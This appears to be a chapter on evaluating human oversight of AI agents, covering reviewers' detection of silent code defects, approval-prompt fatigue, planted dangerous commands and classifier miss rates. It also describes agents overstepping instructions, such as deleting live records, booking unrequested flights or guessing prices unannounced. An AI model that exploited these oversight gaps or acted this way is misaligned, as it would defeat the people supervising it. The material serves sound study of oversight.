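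An organisation might still want a pair that lacks complementarity, because sharing the work saves reviewers' time. By the same calculation, if reviewers really got 90 percent of all cases right, sharing 10,000 audits with Claude Sonnet 5 would produce about 440 more mistakes than having reviewers do them all, but it would save 7,040 reviews, or 16 for each additional mistake. If a review takes 15 minutes and reviewers cost €60 an hour, sharing is cheaper when the average mistake costs less than about €240, not counting the cost of running the agent.

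## Speed, accuracy and confidence in reviewing an agent's finished work

The medical audit example assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of their cases right. Checking that assumption requires cases with known answers, which are expensive to prepare, so evaluators may be tempted to rely on easier measures, such as how long reviewers take, how confident they feel or how hard they find the work. Two experiments from 2026 recorded several of these measures along with detection, and they often gave conflicting results.

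### A display that made reviewers faster

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the record produced by Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that does tasks by operating a web browser. Several of the researchers had helped to build Magentic-UI. The record contains the planned steps, each action and the reason given for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

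In the first of three studies, 12 people gave the agent three tasks at once. Operator and agent together failed in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of the six operators noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

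The second study tried out three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first:

- *Flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- *Citation* justifies the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- *Specification* lists the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent made.

| Display | Wrong answers that operators judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
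|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. The times also include thinking aloud. Participants liked the full original record least, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer ranked it first.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the Specification display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each requirement to highlighted passages in the full record. Twelve new operators each reviewed four answers with the original record and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Operators could search the web themselves, and they rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7.

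| | Original record | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when operators caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when operators missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Operators who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which the correction for small samples reduces to a Hedges' g of 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

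Operators worked faster with the new interface but were little or no more accurate. Those who missed an error were also surer that the agent was right when they used it, which might be a reason to reject the interface.

The published averages imply that operators caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The entire gain in accuracy comes from two right answers, which operators rejected with the original record. The results for time and confidence are also weak because they compare trials selected by their outcome, and the errors that operators caught with one interface may have been easier than those they caught with the other. The interval for confidence treats 22 misses as independent, although the same 12 people made them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

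Speed and accuracy can also improve together. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant were more accurate and 24 to 34 percent faster than people without it.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, operators who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong. In the aquarium task, the agent sensibly looked up the ticket prices but guessed one of them. A flowchart would include the search but might leave out the guess.

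Supporting evidence also persuaded people, even when it didn't cover the faulty step. In the third study, operators often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. The green ticks may have made this worse. The researchers placed them by hand according to the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. They suggest this contributed to the higher confidence.

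Hiding the process isn't a good solution, because operators also used it to find errors. Some felt lost with the Specification display, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other two displays.

Operators also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing, and decided that this was "probably good enough". The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. In the second study, the researchers realised while testing that "insufficient information" was a defensible answer to several tasks. One researcher then had to decide which tasks these were before analysing the results.

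A test that records only whether operators accept or reject the work would count the person with five recipes as having missed an error. An evaluator can avoid this by first asking the operator what is wrong with the work, and then whether they would accept it.

### Silent defects in code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples, ask the agent questions and run automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before they could finish, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

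Each person received two tasks with sound code, two with a silent defect and two with a visible failure, in which the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem. The task order varied between people. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed each person how their own solutions had done.

Operators resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 trials, or 39 percent. Results varied enormously between tasks:

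| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Confidence (1 to 5) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
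| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

Operators caught three quarters of the silent defects in the billing task but almost none in the class-merging task, so results from only one of these tasks would not show how much the catch rate varies.

The six people who rated themselves as beginners in Python resolved 17 percent of silent defects, compared with 39 percent for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57 percent for the seven advanced ones. In this experiment, knowledge of Python mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference.

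These figures measure repair, which is slightly stricter than detection. Operators recognised at least 30 of the defects but failed to fix four of those. The researchers don't report how often operators wrongly questioned sound code, so readers can't calculate d′ or tell how much of the gap between groups came from differences in how readily operators suspected a fault.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

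Dissanayake and colleagues divide oversight into three parts. Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked the work, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did to check it, such as running their own examples. Effective oversight is whether they resolved the defect.

Operators' confidence was almost useless as a sign of effective oversight. They missed a silent defect in 43 trials, and in 34 of those (79 percent) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements as 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Seeing their results didn't make operators' ratings significantly more accurate in the second round.

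*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a larger experiment. In it, 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a function's result is right. They recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without a comment, and made people less accurate than exact comments did. A developer who chose between kinds of comment based on reviewers' confidence could therefore pick a harmful one.

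Trust in the AI is an equally poor guide to how much people check. In an online study, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people judged an AI's answers to questions about videos. In 67 percent of the 217 trials where they gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they said they would still check the AI's work on a similar task. These were stated intentions, and people may check less than they intend to.

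Ratings of thoroughness predicted success better, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's own ratings across tasks. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. Comparisons between people were less useful, because people who generally gave high ratings didn't generally check more. Even within a person, the rating may partly reflect the success it seems to predict, because people gave it after finishing the task, and someone who has just found and repaired a defect has good reason to feel thorough.

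Behaviour was also misleading when the researchers counted only whether people had checked. In 65 of the 71 trials with silent defects (92 percent), operators did something beyond running the required checks. What they did mattered much more:

| Stage reached | Trials |
|---|---|
| Did some additional checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
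| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Operators resolved two more defects without going through all these stages, which brings the total to 28.

In the billing task, for example, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might never show that the program ignores refunds. If an operator enters a charge and an equal refund, the total should be zero, and any other total reveals the defect. In five trials, operators produced evidence of this kind but didn't realise what it meant.

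The share of silent defects that operators resolved rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Their checks more often addressed the right risk, and they understood the results better, though they were no more likely to do additional checking. They probably improved through practice and because they learned that some of their earlier solutions had failed. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, so the first-round result may be more realistic.

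### Pauses, eye movements and heart rate

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded operators' typing and cursor movements, tracked their eyes with smart glasses and measured their heart and breathing with a watch. They did this because an organisation that could recognise careless review from keystrokes or eye movements would not need to plant defects in the work to monitor it.

Time spent not typing was the clearest signal of whether operators resolved a silent defect. They spent 62 percent of the time without typing when they resolved one and 43 percent when they missed it. Typing speed and cursor movement did not differ between the two cases. The researchers suggest that people paused to read and think, which is plausible. But some of the pauses may have come after operators found the defect, while they waited for the agent's correction and read the new code.

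The results for eye movements depended on whom the researchers compared. Across all trials, operators made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute when they resolved a defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. Both results can be true if people who tend to find defects also tend to move their eyes less, while each person moves them slightly more when checking closely. In that case, an alarm triggered by a high fixation rate would mostly flag certain people rather than moments of carelessness.

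The heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish between the three kinds of task, or between resolved and missed defects. They mainly showed that people became calmer during the session. Averaging over a whole task could hide brief changes, so measurements over shorter periods might still provide a useful signal.

### After a visible failure

Overall, operators showed no sign of checking more carefully after seeing the agent fail. They resolved 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after it. But they resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with sound code came in between.

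Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that the effect fades after a single success. They rightly call the evidence only suggestive. If the effect had just faded, the operators' success rate should have returned to about 39 percent, but it fell to 9 percent. Only six people contributed the 11 trials behind that figure, so chance and the choice of tasks could explain much of the drop. The published counts also don't quite match the reported 40 percent overall, because 12 successes and one success make 13 out of 35, or 37 percent. If the missing success belongs to the group of 11 trials, that group's success rate doubles to 18 percent.

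### Whether looking longer reveals more

Operators spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The time for each task ran until the operator had finished with the code, so the 10.8 minutes include repairing the defect and testing the result. The difference therefore doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped operators find the defects they missed. If everyone examined the code for 5.8 minutes, and those who noticed a defect spent another five minutes repairing it, the averages would be the same even if no amount of extra time would have helped the others.

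Differences between tasks don't suggest that time was decisive either. Operators resolved the billing defect most often and spent the least time on that task. They spent 8.7 minutes on the class-merging task, more than on most others, and only one of 12 resolved its defect.

The programmers in the assertion experiment had nothing to repair. According to Kaufman and colleagues, they took 123 seconds on average when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted it. The gap was 27 percent, compared with 86 percent in the experiment with repairs, although the tasks differed in other ways too. Even the smaller gap may not mean that longer checking led to detection, because some of the extra time came after the programmers first suspected an error. In follow-up sessions, ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged an assertion to be wrong,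 they usually worked through an example on which it failed, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

*Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of bowel scans, partly solves this problem by measuring only the time that radiologists spent on scans they called normal, which excludes the time they spent on growths they had found. Radiologists who took longer found slightly more growths. A 16 percent increase in time went with an increase of about 1 percent in the detection rate. An evaluator of code review could measure each operator's time on sound code and check whether slower operators catch more defects elsewhere. But slower operators may differ in skill or caution, so this wouldn't prove that the extra time caused the extra detections.

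Measuring the effect of review time requires assigning that time at random, which neither of the two main experiments did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave all operators the same soft deadline of five minutes, after which a timer turned red but operators could continue. Dissanayake and colleagues describe no time limit per task.

A new version of the coding experiment might randomly assign operators to groups with four, eight or 16 minutes. The clock would stop when an operator reported a specific defect, and any repair would come afterwards. If the hit rate rose with the time limit while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, more time would be improving detection. If the hit rate hardly changed, the original five-minute gap would mostly reflect repair or differences between the people and tasks.

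Earlier experiments suggest that time matters somewhat. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a research review, describes an experiment in which people who tested software under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour. In another experiment, people who reviewed written requirements under time pressure also found fewer defects, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

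A maximum time affects only reviewers who would otherwise have taken longer. A reviewer who accepts the code after five minutes will do so whether the limit is eight minutes or 16. To find out whether such reviewers would catch more if they kept looking, the experimenter also has to set a minimum time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how much checking its reviewers could do and found a clear effect, although the reviewers were AI models. They could look up 0, 1, 3 or 9 items to check a draft, and they caught 0, 32, 48 and 100 percent of the seeded defects, respectively. Nine lookups covered every line. Checking every line may not be enough for people reviewing code, since an operator can read a faulty line without seeing what is wrong with it.

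### Where workload questionnaires belong

The best-known measure of how hard people find a task is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After the task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Dissanayake and colleagues used it after every task, but their paper includes no results from it.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared the questionnaire with a direct measurement of mental effort. Twenty students read short Java programs with and without an AI assistant and then answered questions about them. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. Their response times indicated mental effort, because people respond more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention.

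Reaction times were 11.2 percent longer in the tasks with AI, even though the researchers excluded periods of typing. They were still 6.9 percent longer during the questions afterwards, when students no longer had the assistant. Yet the students' workload ratings did not differ significantly, and neither did their scores on the questions, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it. Many students got full marks, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit. With only 20 people, the study might also have missed a small difference in the ratings. Still, evaluators have a reason not to treat an unchanged workload rating as proof that a tool requires no extra effort.

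Workload ratings are most useful once the evaluator knows the hit and false-alarm rates. If reviewers catch the same number of defects with two tools in about the same time, the less tiring tool is the better choice for people who review code all day. Without those rates, a low workload or good usability rating may only mean that people are checking very little.

### Choosing a substitute for detection

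None of these measures can replace cases with known answers when an organisation chooses between tools. Confidence and trust are the worst substitutes, because a tool can raise them without improving detection. Total time shows how much staff time a review takes, but a shorter review may be efficient or careless. Thoroughness ratings and typing pauses might help identify reviews that need a second look, but only if the evaluator first confirms their link to detection in a test that separates finding a defect from repairing it, and then compares each person with their own usual level.

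The best indicator in the coding experiment was whether the operator produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Operators who did so resolved it in 26 of 35 trials, while the others resolved it in only 2 of 36. An evaluator has to know the defect to recognise such evidence, and so could score detection directly instead. The evidence is still worth examining because it shows what to improve. If operators never run a revealing test, the tool could suggest untested requirements to check. If they run one and misread the result, it could display the expected and actual results side by side.

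## Watching and approving an agent's actions as they happen

Someone who watches an agent at work may have only seconds between the first sign of trouble and the agent deleting a file or sending an email. The timing of the agent's action sets this deadline, so an experimenter can't extend it without changing the task. A reviewer of finished code, by contrast, has time to run another test before deciding.

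Most of what the operator sees is also harmless, and a session can be long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped or somebody interrupted it, but in early January 2026 one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. In that time an agent can produce plans, commands and files faster than anybody can read them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that live observation can catch mistakes early but is often too demanding for people to keep up. The person watching is usually also a user with a job to finish.

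Approving actions one at a time differs from watching them because the agent waits for an answer, so the operator has time to think unless the request expires. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, for example, reviewers receive an emailed request with an expiry date and time. An evaluator needs to know what the agent does when a request expires. If it goes ahead with the action, a reviewer who doesn't answer has in effect approved it, but if it drops the action, the only consequence is delay.

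Some products combine watching and approving. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and requires them to watch it on sensitive sites such as email. It refuses some high-risk tasks altogether.

### Scoring an intervention

Suppose an agent should delete old test records but has opened the live customer database. The wrong name appears on the screen at 0 seconds, the deletion starts at 20 seconds, and after 35 seconds nobody can restore the records. An evaluator can measure:

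- *Detection before the harm:* whether the operator stops the agent within 35 seconds.
- *Delay:* the time from the first visible sign to the stop.
- *Needless interruptions:* how often the operator stops an agent that is doing nothing wrong, per hour or per hundred harmless actions.
- *Recovery:* how much of the damage people can repair after the stop, and whether the agent then finishes the job.

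The main result should be the share of harms that operators prevented, reported with the time they had to act. The average delay before operators intervene is not enough, because 30 seconds can be short enough to save a database but is too long to stop an email that goes out after 10 seconds. The average also leaves out trials in which the harm happened before the operator intervened.

Recovery should be scored separately because stopping an agent can leave its task half done. An operator who stops the deletion at 25 seconds still has to restore the records already lost. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) treats such repairs as a neglected problem, separate from preventing harm.

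It can also be unclear whether an intervention helped, since an agent might have corrected its own mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays runs to estimate what the intervention changed. The five supervisors in its live test were AI models, and the best of them improved results by a net 29.1 points. When supervisors intervened in runs that would have succeeded anyway, the result changed by less than one point, so false alarms did little harm beyond the interruption itself, though that would not be true of every job.

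An experimenter could use the same method to score human operators. The experimenter would save the agent's state when the operator steps in, then continue from there several times with the operator's instruction and several times without it. The repetition is needed because agents vary from run to run. For example, in *CURA* (2026), which tested another AI supervisor, eight tasks turned out worse under supervision, but the supervisor had never intervened in two of them.

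### Four ways of supervising a computer-use agent

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to supervise agents that operated live websites for them. The researchers compared four oversight strategies by delegation structure (how the person and the agent divide the work and the decisions) and engagement level (how closely the person is involved).

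The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected those actions once they were visible. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred.

Prevention alone can still make a large difference, because

share of tasks harmed = share with a problematic action × share of those that the operator fails to correct.

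Suppose that 40 percent of tasks contain a problematic action and operators correct half of these actions, so 20 percent of tasks end in harm. If agreeing on a plan halves the problematic actions, only 10 percent of tasks end in harm, even though operators still correct half of the actions that remain. Without a plan, operators would have to correct 75 percent of problematic actions to get the same result.

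Correction is also harder to measure than exposure. In this example, operators have 40 chances to correct a problem in 100 tasks without a plan, but only 20 with one. The remaining problems may also be harder to spot, because planning has already removed the obvious ones. With 48 people and four strategies, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference in correction, so it is stronger evidence that planning prevents problems than that planning leaves correction unchanged.

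Participants' comments suggest that a stop button may not be enough, because whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment. No strategy did best on everything participants rated, and contexts differed most clearly in how much people trusted the agent.

Evaluators should measure prevention in trials where the agent runs freely from the start, and correction in trials with a planted problem that every operator sees.

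### Long sessions and rare targets

Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment on sustained attention in 1948, after the Royal Air Force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 percent in each of the next three. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, performance stayed near its initial level.

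Only about 0.7 percent of the pointer's movements were double jumps, and rarity makes people miss more targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment that imitated baggage screening, in which people looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

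Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that most of this effect came from people requiring stronger evidence before reporting a target, not from a reduced ability to tell targets from other items. Some misses may also be accidental responses. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Other researchers still found the effect with harder pictures. An approval tool could test the same idea by giving users a few seconds to undo a click.

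These figures may not carry over to agents, because an operator has to understand what a command will do, not just notice a double jump, and agent work is more varied than a blank dial. But the experiments give good reason to expect that a short test with many faults will overstate the share of faults people catch during a long shift with few.

A five-minute trial would have missed the decline Mackworth found. So a monitoring test should last as long as operators will work without a break, and the experimenter should place the dangerous actions at random times so that early and late ones are comparable.

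Testing with a realistic base rate takes more operator time. If 1 percent of actions are dangerous, an operator has to judge 2,000 actions to meet 20 dangerous ones, which takes more than five and a half hours at 10 seconds each. An evaluator could instead give 100 operators 200 actions each, two of them dangerous. Each person would need 33 minutes, and the evaluator could measure the hit rate with the tool across 200 dangerous actions, but would learn almost nothing about any individual operator.

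### Fictitious threats in airport screening

Real bombs are too rare at airports to measure how well security screeners detect them. Threat image projection software therefore occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener either presses a button to report a threat or clears the bag, and then learns that the threat was fictitious.

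The hit rate comes from ordinary shifts, with real queues and the screener's usual machine, so it reflects how well the screener and machine perform together. An airport can compare two scanners this way if comparable staff use both and see comparable threats.

Researchers have also used the records to study working conditions. In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez reported from one airport's records that detection declined during a shift when bags arrived quickly. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger found in 2005 that the method could assess individual screeners reliably, but only with a large library of pictures and months of data. Shorter periods give imprecise estimates. If a screener sees four fictitious threats a day and catches 80 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate still extends about 9 percentage points either way after 20 working days.

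The method changes the job it measures. If 10,000 bags contain one real threat and 200 fictitious ones, almost every threat the screener finds is fictitious. This may keep screeners alert, but the measured hit rate then applies only while the airport keeps inserting pictures. Screeners may also recognise old pictures, or notice that an object lies in a position where no real one could, so a high score with such pictures doesn't prove that they would find a carefully hidden weapon.

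### A planted command among approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment similar to threat image projection. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run whatever the tester answered.

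Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked very slightly, to just under 90 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so a larger share of the late commands may have gone to careless testers. Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous command in advance, and counting everyone who started, would help separate the two explanations.

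The experiment has other limits. Testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. The company also used the results to argue for its own product. Still, the testers missed so many plainly dangerous commands that it would be unwise to assume people review commands carefully when asked to approve them.

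*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the DEF CON security conference, describes a pilot study that would fill one of these gaps. School students in computer science classes decide whether to approve an agent's actions, some of which have hidden changes, missing side effects or misleading summaries. The study counts how many of these problems they catch and how many sound requests they flag. It compares an ordinary confirmation button with requiring students to predict what the action will do before approving it, and with asking them checking questions written by the agent. The abstract gives no results.

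An organisation that wanted to test its developers by planting dangerous commands in their real work would need to fit each command to the current job, because an order to wipe a disk stands out in the middle of a spelling correction. The software should change only the displayed text and hold the agent's real request. It should reveal the test as soon as the developer answers, because someone who thinks the agent tried to delete a database could lose an hour investigating. The developer then needs to see the real request and decide whether to approve it.

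The organisation would have to get the developers' consent and change the commands often enough that nobody could memorise them. It should also record how often people refuse ordinary requests and check a sample of those refusals. Even then, the tests would cover only actions that still produce a prompt.

### What approval logs can show

Many agent actions no longer wait for a person's approval. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode without approval prompts. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that automatically allowed some commands. When prompts appeared, users approved 97 percent of them.

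The approval rate can't show whether people read the prompts. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent, but so might a careless reviewer who approves the dangerous request and rejects a safe one.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may pay more attention to a plan, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, including matters of taste unrelated to safety.

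Experienced users rely less on approval prompts and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with about 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), and experienced users interrupted around 9 percent.

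Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions don't measure how many errors people catch. When Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience. Part of the increase may have occurred because people who disliked the agent stopped using it early, rather than because users learned from experience.

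### A simulated reviewer who tires

Sending more actions for review could let more dangerous ones through if each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation in which an automatic guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score, sends those above a cut-off to a reviewer and lets the rest go ahead.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, n, reaches a capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one is

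1 − 0.02 × (n − C),

but never less than 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60 percent chance of catching a danger in the 45th request and a 20 percent chance from the 65th onwards. The table shows the share of actions that the guard should send to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
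|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under the assumed decline, reviewing every action lets more dangerous ones through than reviewing about two thirds of them. Turan points out that the assumption produces this result. No person reviewed these actions. The measure of how far reviewers agree on what is risky also comes from an AI model, which played three characters. Their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The guard's risk scores are real outputs from rules and an AI model, but one person judged which actions count as dangerous.

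The percentages in the table would not suit an ordinary workplace. Turan chose mostly difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, so even a perfect guard would have to block two thirds of all actions or send them to the reviewer. Where dangerous actions are rare, the best share to send to the reviewer would probably be far smaller. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's participants recovered after a rest, so splitting the 125 requests between several people or sessions could remove much of the effect.

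The figures from Anthropic's testers allow a rough check. Suppose that people really catch 17 percent of dangerous commands in their first 50 requests and 5 percent afterwards. If a reviewer sees all 500 requests that an agent makes in a day, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the share caught is

(50 × 17 + 450 × 5) ÷ 500 = 6.2 percent.

If a guard sends only the 50 riskiest requests, and these include 70 percent of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 0.7 × 17 percent, or about 12 percent, of all dangerous requests. In this example, sending fewer requests is better if the guard's selection includes more than about 37 percent of the dangerous ones. Both results are poor, and a guard that blocked the riskiest requests itself would prevent far more harm.

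### Designing and testing alerts

An alert can tell the operator when to look, which matters most when one person watches several agents. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What’s Wrong*, describe a model from robotics that estimates how many machines one person can handle. In its simplest form, the number is

time a machine can work alone ÷ time it needs from the operator + 1.

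If an agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person could supervise six agents. But several agents may need help at once, and the operator needs time to understand each situation. When researchers accounted for the resulting waits, the number of vehicles an operator could manage fell by 36 to 67 percent. With a similar reduction, one person could supervise only two to four agents.

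Bahodi and colleagues asked people without specialist experience to watch three or six simulated robots on a map, with or without a list of warnings beside it. One robot strayed from its route every five seconds, regardless of how many there were, so people watching six robots had more to monitor but no more faults to catch. This separated the effect of the number of robots from the effect of the number of faults. The warnings drew people's gaze, but that doesn't show that people dealt with the faults in time.

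An alert that arrives too late is useless, but an early one rests on less evidence and is more likely to be false. Bahodi and colleagues cite a driving study in which people trusted a skid warning less when more of its alarms came early. Since most agent actions are harmless, even a fairly accurate alert system can produce mostly false alarms.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this compromise from an earlier version of its classifier. A quick first check flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of everything flagged cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

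The content of an alert may matter as much as its timing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that people oversee changes to the terms of the job instead of approving single actions. If a user asked an agent to compare flights and it started to book one, the user would see an alert that the agent was going beyond its instructions. Such alerts might help people recognise the risky moments that participants in the four-strategy experiment sometimes overlooked, but an evaluator would still have to test this.

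Alerts can also make people stop looking for anything else. In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Until then, actions that the classifier wrongly allows can go ahead without human review. *CURA* found that an AI supervisor did equally well when it used alarms to review only half as much of the work. A human supervisor might do worse, because people can become complacent when the alarm is silent.

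A test of alerts therefore has to include both false alarms and dangerous actions that trigger no alarm. Some of the dangerous actions should come long after the last alarm. Dissanayake and colleagues found hints that people check more carefully for a short time after a visible failure, so operators tested only just after an alarm could seem more watchful than they usually are.

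## Whether test results predict oversight at work

Suppose a vendor reports that operators using its code-review tool catch 80 percent of faults. A company that relies on this figure makes several assumptions, some much less plausible than others. It assumes that its own coding agent makes similar faults, that its reviewers are as skilled and attentive as the people in the test and have as much time, and that none of this will change after it buys the tool.

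### Which faults the test contains

A hit rate is an average over the faults in the test, so it depends on how many there are of each kind. Suppose operators catch 90 percent of visible defects and 40 percent of silent ones. If 80 percent of the faults in the test are visible, the overall hit rate is

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent.

If only 30 percent of the faults at work are visible, the same operators will catch 55 percent of all faults. Readers can redo this calculation for their own mix of faults only if the evaluator reports the hit rate for each kind.

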